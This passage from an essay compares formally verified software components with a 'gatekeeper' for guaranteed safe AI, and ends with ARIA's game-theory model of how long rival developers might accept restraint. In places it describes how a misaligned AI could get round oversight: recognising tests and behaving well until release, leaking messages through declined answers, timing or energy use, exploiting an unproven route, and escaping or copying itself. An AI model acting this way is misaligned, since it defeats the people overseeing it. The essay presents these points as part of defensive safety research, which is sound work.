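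The next test was harder and more realistic, because few companies can replace all their software. The researchers added a second computer to the quadcopter and used seL4 to divide it into two isolated compartments. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other held Linux, an ordinary operating system, with an unverified camera program. The helicopter had a similar arrangement. This time the red team started with full control of the Linux compartment. In six weeks they could neither get out of it nor disrupt the flight of either aircraft. In one test they destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was in the air, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

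In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area. It worked even when a maintenance worker had loaded malware or a camera had arrived with malware already installed.

This is good evidence that a small amount of verified code can protect a vehicle from a large amount of bad code. But the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks, and the proofs couldn't stop someone from jamming the radio. The human testers had six weeks, whereas AI can search for much longer. A longer search won't find a mistake that a sound proof has ruled out, but it may find places where the real machine differs from the proof's assumptions. Fisher, who wrote the account with two colleagues, led the programme.

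A programme like this could also produce early results for someone with short timelines, even if advanced AI arrived before it ended. The original had three phases of 18 months, so a similar one that began in January 2027 and ran at the same pace would end in mid-2031. But the rebuilt quadcopter was ready for testing after 16 months, which on the new schedule would be spring 2028.

### A firewall for the power grid

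Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent many of their signals along dedicated wires. Many of these signals now travel over the internet, where attackers can reach them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the agency's programme, chose a verified firewall for these point-to-point links as his leading candidate for a demonstration. Dalrymple, who was also first author of the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, gave timelines as a reason: "we need to make an impact sooner".

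For example, suppose a control room sends commands to an electrical substation, with a firewall box at each end of the link. The engineers might specify that the substation's box passes on a command if and only if

- the control room's box sent exactly that command,
- the substation's box has not already delivered it, and
- the command is on a list of permitted ones.

The rule against delivering a command twice is easy to forget. Without it, an attacker could record a genuine command to disconnect a power line and send it again during a later storm. The box would carry out the command, and the proof that it meets its specification would still be valid, because the specification didn't include the rule.

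The world model has to describe the message format, the processor and what an attacker can do. In the model, an attacker can read, change, delay or invent any message on the internet, but can't open the box or learn its secret keys. The engineers then prove that all three conditions hold on every path by which the program can release a command. As with the insulin pump, they also prove that the program releases every command that meets the conditions. They have to assume that nobody can break the encryption, because mathematicians haven't proved this for the ciphers in common use.

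Engineers are already trying to verify a similar piece of software. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project on WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted links, including links to industrial control systems. Before two machines exchange data through WireGuard, they agree on fresh keys in a handshake. Galois, which also worked on DARPA's quadcopter, and Math, Inc. are trying to prove that about 1,200 lines of handshake code in Linux follow the protocol and make no memory errors. At the original seL4 rate, this would take almost three person-years, but they hope to finish in days or weeks with AI's help. If they fail, they plan to document where the tools fell short.

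Success would still leave the rest of Linux unverified, and a flaw there might let an attacker take over the machine and ignore the handshake. The DARPA researchers solved this by running the critical code in its own compartment on seL4. A firewall's engineers could do the same, but they would also have to verify that they had set up the compartments correctly.

The box then has to be installed in a real substation. Ammann favours components that fit onto existing systems at the edge of a network, so a utility could keep its old equipment and put the box between it and the internet. Its staff would still have to distribute keys, test the box without cutting off anyone's power, and decide which commands to permit. If they permit too few, they may be unable to respond to an emergency, and if they permit too many, the box gives little protection.

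Verified components should be easier to adopt than a gatekeeper, because a utility that installs a verified firewall protects itself whatever other utilities do. Adoption can still take a long time.

### Who argues for this course

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) start from a short timeline. They cite a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that human-level AI is likely by 2027 and will probably lead to superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. They see a significant probability of transformative AI by 2030, and argue that if that probability is greater than, say, 10%, people must start preparing immediately.

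Their advice is mostly to prepare for better tools. They reason that a team in 2024 might spend a year building a safe controller for an industrial process, when two years later an AI might produce a verified one in an afternoon. So several of their fourteen proposed projects would make such tools more useful, for example by improving how people write specifications and by translating between proof languages. Others would produce demonstrations, such as a provably secure camera system that people could copy after a first AI-caused disaster.

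One of the fourteen is to put guaranteed safe AI itself into practice, so Goldhaber and Omohundro don't treat components as a rival to the gatekeeper. They think expanding the "formally safe zone" would make it harder for any AI to take over, and would also provide a foundation for later work.

Some of their hopes were too high. In their optimistic scenario, people would adapt Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to write verified software, and the world's software vulnerabilities would quickly disappear. The flaws Claude found in 2026 show how far this was from happening.

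Another of the projects, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, led to a bet. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, predicted that nobody would try to build such a lock or that the attempt would fail. A supporter, evidently Goldhaber, staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if the lock has no formally verified design or nobody has made at least three copies of it. Otherwise, experts who have seen the design have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock.

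At those odds, the supporter needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even, ignoring possible draws. He later wrote that his probability had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. Because a lock is a physical object, the delay is weak evidence about whether a verified firewall is possible. But it does show that even a project people agree is worth trying can be slow to start, which delays any reduction in risk.

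Evan Miyazono, who leads the nonprofit Atlas Computing, prefers bounded systems for a somewhat different reason. In *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2024), he says that AI can have "quantitative safety guarantees in scoped domains", as other kinds of engineering do. He hopes that if people see that products with such guarantees are easy and rewarding to build, research will shift towards abilities that favour defenders. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that AI could make verification widespread across critical systems "in years not decades". Widespread verification would be worth pursuing on almost any timeline, but a short one makes it more urgent.

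In 2024, *Announcing Atlas Computing* contrasted the nonprofit's work with Dalrymple's. Dalrymple was then using systems such as the UK electrical grid to study how proofs might prevent risks from general AI and superintelligence. By November 2025, Dalrymple also wanted a bounded product, the firewall. Atlas Computing has since taken on the problem of specifications and, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, will develop an AI tool to generate, review and validate them.

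A reader of an essay by Ammann defending guaranteed safe AI thought most of the plan would be of little use if AI came soon, because it would work only with AI so capable that the plan would no longer matter. But the reader thought the part about securing software was worth saving. A critic in the same discussion welcomed better software security but did not consider it an AI safety agenda.

The critic's distinction seems too sharp. If a hostile government steals a company's most capable model, it can remove the company's safeguards. A verified server that makes such theft harder is therefore part of AI safety, even if its engineers did not design it with AI in mind.

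### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that "Safety is a system property", meaning that it depends on the people and organisations around a machine as well as on the machine. For example, suppose every substation's firewall meets its specification, and an attacker floods all the links with junk messages during a storm. The firewalls let no false commands through, but the flood also stops the real ones, so the control room can't prevent a blackout even though every theorem about the firewalls is still true.

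One reply is that engineers can prove properties of combinations of parts. The DARPA researchers gave each part a contract that guaranteed certain properties of its outputs if its inputs met certain assumptions. They then used software to check the contracts together and prove properties of the whole system. If engineers tried this for the grid and required that the control room could always reach the substations, they would be unable to complete the proof and would know that they needed a backup link.

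Proving a whole system safe works when one team can describe the system and say what it must do. It won't make a country safe, because thousands of organisations own the country's computers and nobody has a specification for all of them together. The component strategy only needs the verified parts to remove enough risk to justify the effort, even if the whole remains unsafe.

### Ways round the proof

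A capable attacker will avoid the verified part and trick an employee, tamper with a supplier's product or exploit the hardware. ARIA accepts this, and estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes attacks that rely on methods such as phishing or compromising a supplier. Even perfect code everywhere would therefore leave most of today's losses in place.

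The earlier comparison of strategies assumed that verified components would remove 10% of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2028. Suppose verified software stopped every pure cyberattack on half of the systems that matter, and attackers didn't switch to other methods. If pure cyberattacks cause 30–40% of the harm from all cyberattacks, components would remove 15–20% of that harm. If cyberattacks accounted for half of the catastrophic risk, components would remove 7.5–10% of the total. These rather generous assumptions give at most 10%, so that estimate looks high for 2028. But the 30–40% is a share of today's financial losses, and pure cyberattacks could become a larger part of the danger if AI makes flaws easier to find.

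Flaws also remain in the parts that nobody has verified. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output matches the original program. In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr tested many compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. The ones in CompCert were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Regehr's team had found no case in which the verified middle part produced wrong code, as Fisher and colleagues recount. An attacker would therefore do better to look for flaws outside the verified part.

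All software runs on hardware, and many memory chips are vulnerable to an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory is reliable can't rule this out.

ARIA replies that each verified layer leaves fewer places to attack, so defenders can concentrate on the rest. This argument is convincing, since an attack that needs a bribed employee or a tampered chip is harder to repeat against a thousand targets than one that needs only a network connection. ARIA also wants to extend proofs from programs down to processors, but this will take longer because engineers often lack a precise description of what a processor does.

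### Replacing what is already installed

A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post estimated that their vision would take at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan project, even with powerful AI. A defender of the post replied that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but still worried about changing what programmers do and upgrading existing infrastructure, especially physical equipment.

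The history of car security supports the commenter. In 2011 researchers showed they could replace all the software in a car without touching the car. In 2015 two hackers took control of a Jeep on a highway while a journalist was driving it, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Fisher and colleagues point out that the 2015 demonstration revealed no fundamentally new problem. The recall came only after people had seen a frightening example, four years after the research.

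Goldhaber and Omohundro expect the same pattern with AI, so they want designs ready before a disaster creates the demand. Ammann compares the task to the work that kept computers from failing at the start of 2000, but that work had a fixed, known deadline. If the first AI-caused disaster comes in 2027 and transformative AI in 2028, there will be little time to install anything. The designs won't help if the first disaster is itself the catastrophe.

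Boxes that fit onto old equipment are a better answer because they avoid most of the replacement. They also avoid the need to prove things about old software. Fisher and colleagues advise against such proofs because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. The objection is therefore much weaker for a few hundred important links than for the world's software. Still, counting on covering more than a small share of critical systems by 2028 would be optimistic.

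### An AI with permission

The strongest objection to verified components is that many dangerous acts wouldn't require breaking into anything. A utility might let an AI run its grid, and the AI might have goals its developers never intended. Its commands would come from the control room with valid credentials, so the firewall would correctly let them through. Similarly, seL4 can stop a program from exceeding its permissions, but it can't check whether someone should have granted them.

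Engineers can reduce the damage by verifying limits on what a system can do, as well as credentials. The DARPA geofence stopped the helicopter from leaving its zone even when the bad instructions came from inside. A substation could likewise refuse any command that would overload a line, whoever sent it. Verified compartments could also keep an AI from reaching files, networks or copies of itself that it has no permission to use. This is probably the strongest reason for people worried about misaligned AI to support component work.

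These limits work only where people can say in advance what must never happen. It is easier to describe an overloaded line than to describe manipulating an employee or designing a weapon during legitimate research, and the AI might do either of the latter without breaking a software rule. Another commenter on the 2024 post similarly objected that verified social and technical infrastructure wouldn't address threats such as AI-created bioweapons. The reply was that the low ambition was only for an initial stage, on which more advanced protections would depend. That is reasonable if AI develops slowly, but someone who chose components because they expect transformative AI in 2028 can't count on having a later stage.

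## Why others say only a gatekeeper finished in time would matter

People who favour verified components accept that many dangers will remain, and hope that each proof reduces the total danger a little. Advocates of a gatekeeper think this approach stops working once an AI is more capable than the people overseeing it.

Suppose an AI could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, and engineers have proved that nine of them can't happen. If accidents were equally likely to happen in any of the ten ways, the proofs would prevent 90% of them. But an AI that wants to cause the catastrophe, and is capable enough to examine all ten ways, will use the tenth, so the nine proofs won't prevent it even though they are valid.

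Steve Omohundro wrote in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a complex system with no proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness. If he is right, a gatekeeper that is 90% finished when such an AI arrives may protect us little better than no gatekeeper.

### Proof as the only path

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a world in which people would write down requirements, AI would find proofs that a system meets them, and special hardware would block any program without a proof. They argue that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes.

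In one of their scenarios, terrorists want to use an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. Tegmark and Omohundro would put a check at every stage. The AI would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans. Computer chips would not run uncertified AI, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would need their own safety proofs to operate.

This would require chip factories, laboratories and drone makers all over the world to take part, so it is much less likely to be adopted than a gatekeeper that one developer can install around its own AI. But the checks would also restrain AI whose developers had refused to use a gatekeeper.

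The paper's subtitle calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI", and its abstract calls it the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. The abstract's claim is close to true by definition, since the guarantee it refers to is a proof. To conclude that other approaches aren't worth relying on, one must also believe that AI will find whatever those approaches miss. This is plausible for an AI far more capable than any person. But an AI at the level of a good human hacker might overlook the tenth route, or get caught while exploring it, so the nine proofs would help a lot against it.

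The same reasoning weakens the case for a gatekeeper, because nobody can prove that its world model is right. Its defenders have the fairly good reply that a gatekeeper closes all but one of an AI's connections to the world and examines whatever passes through that one, whereas component engineers leave many connections open and secure only some of them. An AI behind a gatekeeper can't freely experiment on the world to find the model's errors. This makes the errors harder to find, but the AI may still find them by reasoning.

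Tegmark has since changed his emphasis. The 2023 plan relied partly on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's inner workings produce its behaviour. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed using powerful networks to write formally verified programs and deploying those programs instead of the networks. He conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge this way the more intelligent the network is, so superintelligent AI might be easier to control than today's AI. If he is right, this would greatly help the gatekeeper's builders, but a short timeline gives them little time to discover any error in the conjecture.

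### What tests leave open

In ARIA's 2024 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple considered two of the usual ways of testing AI and argued that such methods can't do the gatekeeper's job.

In an evaluation, testers choose a set of questions, sample the model's answers and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. If the rate is low enough, the developer releases the model. If testers see no unsafe answers to 10,000 questions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 unsafe answers to a million similar questions. The larger problem is that users may ask quite different questions, including ones designed to get round the safeguards. They can also build the model into software that calls it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone could sample.

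In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can from a model, and the developer releases it if they fail. They can be ingenious, but there are few of them and they can't try everything.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that limits the probability of harm under every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a deceptive AI might recognise signs of a test and behave well until after its release. More testers and more questions would help little against such an AI, and a more capable one is likely to be better at recognising tests.

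This is a sound argument that tests can't provide a guarantee. But it doesn't show that half a dozen different tests would all miss the same dangerous AI, and Bowman's bumpers rely on at least one test catching it. The case against tests is therefore strongest for AI well beyond human ability, where Bowman also expects his approach to fail.

### The gatekeeper at work on a power grid

Dalrymple sketched an early design in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI companies often train one large network to do everything. Dalrymple proposed splitting the work into three stages: learning a model of the world and finding out what people want, planning with that model, and acting. People could then examine the model and the plan before the system acted.

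He hoped this would end the acute risk period, when a single badly built or misused AI could cause a catastrophe that existing defences would not stop. The plan assumed that scientists could understand a sufficiently detailed world model, that people could state safety conditions in its terms, and that AI could make the checking fast enough without being able to affect whether the result was correct.

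ARIA's 2024 thesis turned the sketch into a workflow, with balancing a power grid as one possible demonstration. The numbers in the following example are invented.

First, AI helps engineers write the world model. It extracts data from spreadsheets and technical drawings, cleans the data, finds equations in scientific papers, and discusses each part of the model with the engineers, much as programmers review each other's code. The engineers have to audit the result, because every later step relies on it. For a small town, the model might state that in any five minutes

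- demand rises by at most 4 megawatts,
- wind power falls by at most 10 megawatts, and
- the gas plant breaks down with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

In the model, a running gas plant can also replenish any reserve power the town has used before the next five minutes begin. The limits on demand and wind have no probabilities attached, because the engineers don't claim to know how likely each value is, but the limit on breakdowns is a probability. ARIA wanted a modelling language that could handle both kinds of uncertainty together.

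The engineers and the AI then write the specification, which here requires that the probability of anyone losing power in the next 24 hours is at most 1%. A more careful version would compare each outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so that an outage a storm would have caused anyway wouldn't count against the AI.

Next, the developers train a controller by adapting a powerful AI model into a network that is easier to verify. Whenever the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, the developers can add it to the training data.

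Suppose the trained controller always keeps 15 megawatts of battery power in reserve. An AI searching for a proof might find this one. As long as the gas plant is running, the worst shortfall in five minutes is 4 + 10 = 14 megawatts. The reserve covers it, and the plant then restores the reserve, so the same reasoning applies to the next five minutes. People can therefore lose power only if the plant breaks down. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so the probability of a breakdown that day is at most 288 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.29%, which is within the limit.

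A proof checker goes through every step and accepts the proof. It would reject any proof offered for a cheaper controller that kept only 12 megawatts in reserve, because demand could rise by 4 megawatts just as wind power fell by 10. This may be very rare in practice, but the model doesn't include its probability. After rejecting a proof, the checker would return an error message or a counterexample, and the AI could try again.

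People still have to decide whether the guarantee is good enough. A 0.29% daily chance of an outage allows about one a year, and the town might want fewer. ARIA planned to pay social scientists to develop ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy a system. It also came to accept some weaker guarantees, such as estimates that are certain to become correct only with unlimited computing time.

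Finally, a backup policy takes over when verification fails. Ammann describes one arrangement that pairs the advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to prove that the simple controller could still take over safely a couple of steps from now, not that the advanced controller will stay safe all day. On the grid, the simple controller might keep 30 megawatts in reserve, which costs more but covers much larger changes than the model allows. If demand suddenly rose by 6 megawatts in five minutes, a monitor would detect that the model was wrong and hand control to the simple controller.

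A backup works for a power grid because the grid has a conservative option that is nearly always safe. Many of the things people want from a powerful AI have no such option. A backup can't undo the release of a program on the internet or the publication of a molecule's design, so the proof would have to cover all the later effects in advance.

ARIA deliberately looked for favourable first applications, in subjects that scientists understood well and where small errors in the starting data would not ruin the predictions. Besides grids, the candidates included supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. These criteria were sensible for a demonstration, but success on a grid would be weak evidence about AI that deals with people.

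ARIA intended to keep most of the machine-learning research secret because a method for making AI obey any specification would also work for harmful ones.

### Models that are rough but right

Ammann wrote with two critics particularly in mind. Andrew Dickson had published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who made the bet about the lock, had given a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

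Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. He adds that a model of a physical system needs detailed data about the system's initial state, which is often impossible to get. He thinks one would have to simulate a whole human body to predict whether a new virus would harm someone. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

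Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be perfectly accurate while leaving the actual temperature open. Such a model also needs less data. The engineers in the grid example need to know only how fast total demand can rise, not who is about to boil a kettle.

She applies the same idea to viruses, which avoids having to simulate a body. One could check every protein that the virus's genes encode against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a cell. If none could, the virus can't infect a human. The rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, which she accepts.

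This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would work. But the rule would let through a virus that destroys crops, or a gene for a poison. People could add rules for those threats, but they would have to think of them first, and they wanted a gatekeeper because they can't list everything a more capable AI might try.

Omohundro makes a more modest claim about DNA in his comment on the essay. He says a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that nobody could make the synthesis machine produce anything else. He denies that he and Tegmark wanted a machine to work out which sequences are safe, which leaves that hard question to the board. Engineers could much more plausibly prove that limit on the machine, but it is well short of the 2023 scenario, in which the design itself needed a proof of safety.

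Ammann's example of a successful rough model is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its makers trained it in a simulation, where the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model. They represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's errors. Because the robot loses only a point when its model is wrong, the example shows that rough models can be useful but not that people can build ones that are safe to rely on.

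Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware. This seems workable for software on a chip, but people would still have to inspect a power station in person.

### Bounds that are true but useless

A bound is vacuous if it is true but uninformative, like a proof that the probability of disaster is at most 100%. In what is evidently his comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can find sound approximations that aren't vacuous.

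This could happen on the grid. If the engineers are unsure about the wind and allow for a fall of 60 megawatts, the controller needs 64 megawatts in reserve. If they also allow for attacks on the gas plant and sudden changes in how people use electricity, there may be no affordable controller that passes.

Dickson's criticism that advocates promise a failure rate of zero is true of only some of them. Tegmark and Omohundro did write as if proofs could rule out misuse altogether. But Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the 2024 proposal allows the specification itself to include probabilities of harm, so a system can pass with a small risk. This doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts whether the risk would be small enough to be of use.

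Hatfield-Dodds also says that a system with a real guarantee would not need monitoring. This is wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks. His better objection is that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when they argue the method is feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue it is important.

Ammann partly concedes this. She doesn't think the approach suits problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open. She replies that the same workflow could produce many narrow systems that together would cover a lot, and that their first important use would be securing critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, but close to the case for components. The narrow systems would have gaps between them, which a capable AI would find if it finds every gap.

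Ammann had written that the approach was for AI that might be able to exploit human psychology. A second commenter, who had done part of a PhD on getting computers to write programs, asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it.

The essay offers a partial answer. If a task has only one correct solution, and the AI must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other exists, it can only give that answer or decline. The AI therefore controls at most one bit of information per use, and it can't hide a message in the answer. Another commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation below some number of bits, and limiting use of the AI to stay under that number.

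A million uses could carry a million bits, enough for about 20,000 words of plain text. But to send most messages, the AI would have to decline many questions it could answer, which people would probably notice. It could also send information through its response time or energy use, as the commenter warned, so the builders would have to hide those too.

The idea is clever but suits only a narrow range of work, because most useful tasks, such as writing a program or planning a business, have many acceptable solutions. One could ask for the first suitable program in alphabetical order, but proving that no earlier one would do is usually much harder than proving that a given program works. Ammann suggests limiting the AI's freedom of choice instead of eliminating it, which would allow more tasks but also more room for manipulation. The second commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable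 work would remain, and the essay gives no estimate. This is probably the most damaging unanswered question for a gatekeeper that has to compete with unrestricted AI.

One supporter who works on the approach thinks "guaranteed" is the wrong word for it and sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several. In this supporter's view, errors can come only from a mismatch between the model and the world or between the specification and what people want. That is an advantage over testing, where nobody knows where the errors might be. But it supports including a gatekeeper in a portfolio, as Ammann also concludes, not the claim that nothing else would matter.

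### A schedule with two deadlines

In 2022 Dalrymple thought his plan would take five to ten years. He said that Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, estimated 30 to 60 years. That second-hand figure deserves less weight than a forecast in Leahy's own words, but it matters a good deal which estimate is closer.

On Dalrymple's estimate, the gatekeeper would be ready between 2027 and 2032. On the one he attributed to Leahy, it would be ready between 2052 and 2082. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the gatekeeper might just be ready on the first estimate and has no chance on the second. If AI arrives in 2050, the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the gatekeeper is at least 18 years early on the first and still at least two years late on the second. So two people with exactly the same AI timeline could disagree completely about whether to start.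 (Dalrymple also hoped that developers might agree to wait, and he later concluded that the full plan would come too late.)

The finish date also depends on AI's progress. ARIA expected engineers to write the world models with help from AI assistants at or near human level. Dickson thinks this defeats the plan. He accepts that AI will help with proofs, but sees little sign that it will soon help enough with modelling and specification. He argues that human experts have put millions of hours into those problems, so even a great many expert-level AIs might not solve them. If solving them takes superintelligence, the gatekeeper would be finished only after the danger had arrived. Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves raised a version of this worry, that AI might not be able to turn its own knowledge into checkable code until it reached AGI.

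Ammann answers that the AI doesn't need to be general. Developers could train narrow systems to suggest parts of a model, find contradictions and produce surprising counterexamples, much as AI already helps programmers. People would still write and audit the models, so that an AI with hidden goals couldn't secretly add something to them.

Ammann also expected rapid progress on proofs, and she was right. But Dickson had granted this, and faster proofs don't speed up the people who have to audit the model. His argument is too pessimistic in one respect. The builders of a first gatekeeper need a model that is cautious enough to be safe and precise enough to approve some valuable work, not a complete model of biology or human behaviour. Present or slightly better AI might well be enough for a grid, but Dickson's doubt seems justified for an AI that does general research.

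Ammann also argued in early 2025 that the world did not appear to be in a "hard take-off", a sudden and very rapid rise in AI's abilities. The gatekeeper's builders need this to remain true, because they need a period when AI can help them build it but can't yet defeat it. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes a long period less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

The gatekeeper has to be ready before AI becomes too dangerous to use without it, but even then it may work only for a limited time. Ammann describes the approach as suitable for AI that could escape from its developers, copy itself or improve itself, but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI beyond that limit might act through effects that no human-audited world model includes. People therefore have to use the gatekeeper to achieve something lasting before AI becomes too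 capable for it to contain.

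## How many years of restraint the gatekeeper plan could ask for

A gatekeeper helps only while powerful AI stays behind it, and a developer who agrees to keep it there gives up money and may lose to a rival who doesn't. In an appendix to ARIA's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple used game theory to estimate how long rivals might rationally accept this restriction. ARIA concluded that they could agree to the plan if it took less than 15 years and restricted AI meanwhile produced more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

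### Two players and one choice

The players might be companies or countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. A player who chooses restraint ("safe design" in the thesis) uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period ends. A player who races ("mainstream") uses it without that limit.

On the scale of payoffs, winning the race with unrestricted AI that causes no accident is worth 1. A catastrophic accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever caused it. Dalrymple also assumes that

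- the winner's AI causes an accident with a probability of 50% if it is unrestricted and 0.6% if it is restricted,
- each player has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice,
- a restrained player beats a racing one only 5% of the time,
- a player who loses to unrestricted AI keeps a fraction β of the winner's value, set at 10%, and
- a player who loses to restricted AI keeps at least 99%, because its owner is supposed to share the benefits.

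If both players race, half the time there is an accident and they get nothing. Otherwise each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55. So each player's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275.

If only one player races, that player wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those wins. The racer's expected payoff is therefore 0.475, plus a little from the cases in which the restrained player wins. The restrained player's expected payoff is less than 0.1.

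If both players hold back, each gets a payoff of about 0.99α, where α is the fraction of unrestricted AI's value that a player still gets after choosing restraint. The factor of 0.99 reflects small deductions for accidents and for losing.

### What waiting costs

Restraint lasts T years. During that time, restricted AI produces a fraction α0 of what unrestricted AI would, and afterwards the players can safely have everything. The discount factor γ makes each year's income worth slightly less than the year before's. Dalrymple set γ at 1/1.0533 because the US federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, was 5.33%. The formula is

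α = α0(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here γᵀ is the share of all future value, after discounting, that comes more than T years from now. If T is 10, that share is 59.5%, and the players keep all of it. They keep only α0 of the other 40.5%. For the outcome ARIA hoped a successful programme would bring about, α0 is 16.9%, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 66%. (Elsewhere in the thesis, the same outcome has an α0 of 16.6% or 20%, but this moves α by less than two percentage points.)

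### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

The payoffs can produce three kinds of game. In a deadlock, both players would rather race each other than hold back together, so there is nothing to negotiate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each does best by matching the other's choice. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, although each could leave to catch a hare alone.

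ARIA marked three points on a chart. The thesis prints the payoffs only for the last one, but its assumptions determine the others.

| Point on the chart | T | α0 | α | Both hold back | Race against a restrained rival | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
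| Reality after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |

The game is a deadlock until α reaches about 28%, where 0.99α passes 0.275 and holding back together becomes worth more than racing each other. It is then a prisoner's dilemma until α reaches about 50.5%, where holding back together becomes worth more than racing against a rival who holds back, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

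The second boundary is close to one half because a player who races against a restrained rival almost always wins but has a 50% chance of an accident. Racing is therefore worth about half of what AI could offer, and restraint is the better choice only if it preserves more than that.

If restricted AI produced nothing, the game would be a stag hunt for T up to 13 years and would become a deadlock at just under 25 years. With an α0 of 5%, it remains a stag hunt up to 14.2 years. ARIA's condition that T be less than 15 years and α0 more than 5% is therefore slightly too generous, because a 15-year plan would need an α0 of nearly 9%.

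### Years matter more than money

If T is 10 years, raising α0 from 5% to 12% raises α only from about 62% to 64%. Finishing a year earlier, with α0 still at 5%, raises α slightly more. The builders of a gatekeeper would therefore help cooperation about as much by saving one year as by more than doubling what restricted AI can earn.

In the model, rivals could agree even to a complete pause of 13 years, with no income from superhuman AI, so their restraint doesn't depend on the gatekeeper's earnings. The gatekeeper's main contribution is to end the waiting safely, which a pause alone wouldn't do. Real developers may care more about earnings than those in the model, since they have to pay for their computers every year and can go bankrupt.

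This matters for the question Ammann's commenter asked about how much valuable work would remain if the AI could give only provably unique answers. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple estimated that roughly 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write such a specification.

He described how they might specify a protective mask so that only one design could be best. After setting the cost, weight and efficiency, they would add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and then the most uniform curvature. Many of these criteria would matter to nobody, which suggests that requiring a unique answer adds a lot of work.

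The 5–12% is a share of the whole economy, so it can't be used directly as α0, which is a share of what unrestricted AI would produce. If unrestricted AI could do work worth half of today's GDP, 5–12% of GDP would make α0 10–24%. If it would create new wealth worth twice today's GDP, α0 would be 2.5–6%. But moving α0 from 2.5% to 24% moves α only from 61% to 69% when T is 10. If the model is right, the low estimate is bad news for the gatekeeper's owners but makes little difference to whether rivals could agree to use the gatekeeper.

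### How dangerous the players must think AI is

Dalrymple chose the 50% chance of an accident as the "minimally confident" value, not as a forecast. When there are only two outcomes, 50% minimises the largest possible distance from the truth, which makes it a reasonable way to represent ignorance. But the players in a game act on what they believe, and a company's leaders may believe an accident is much more or less likely than that.

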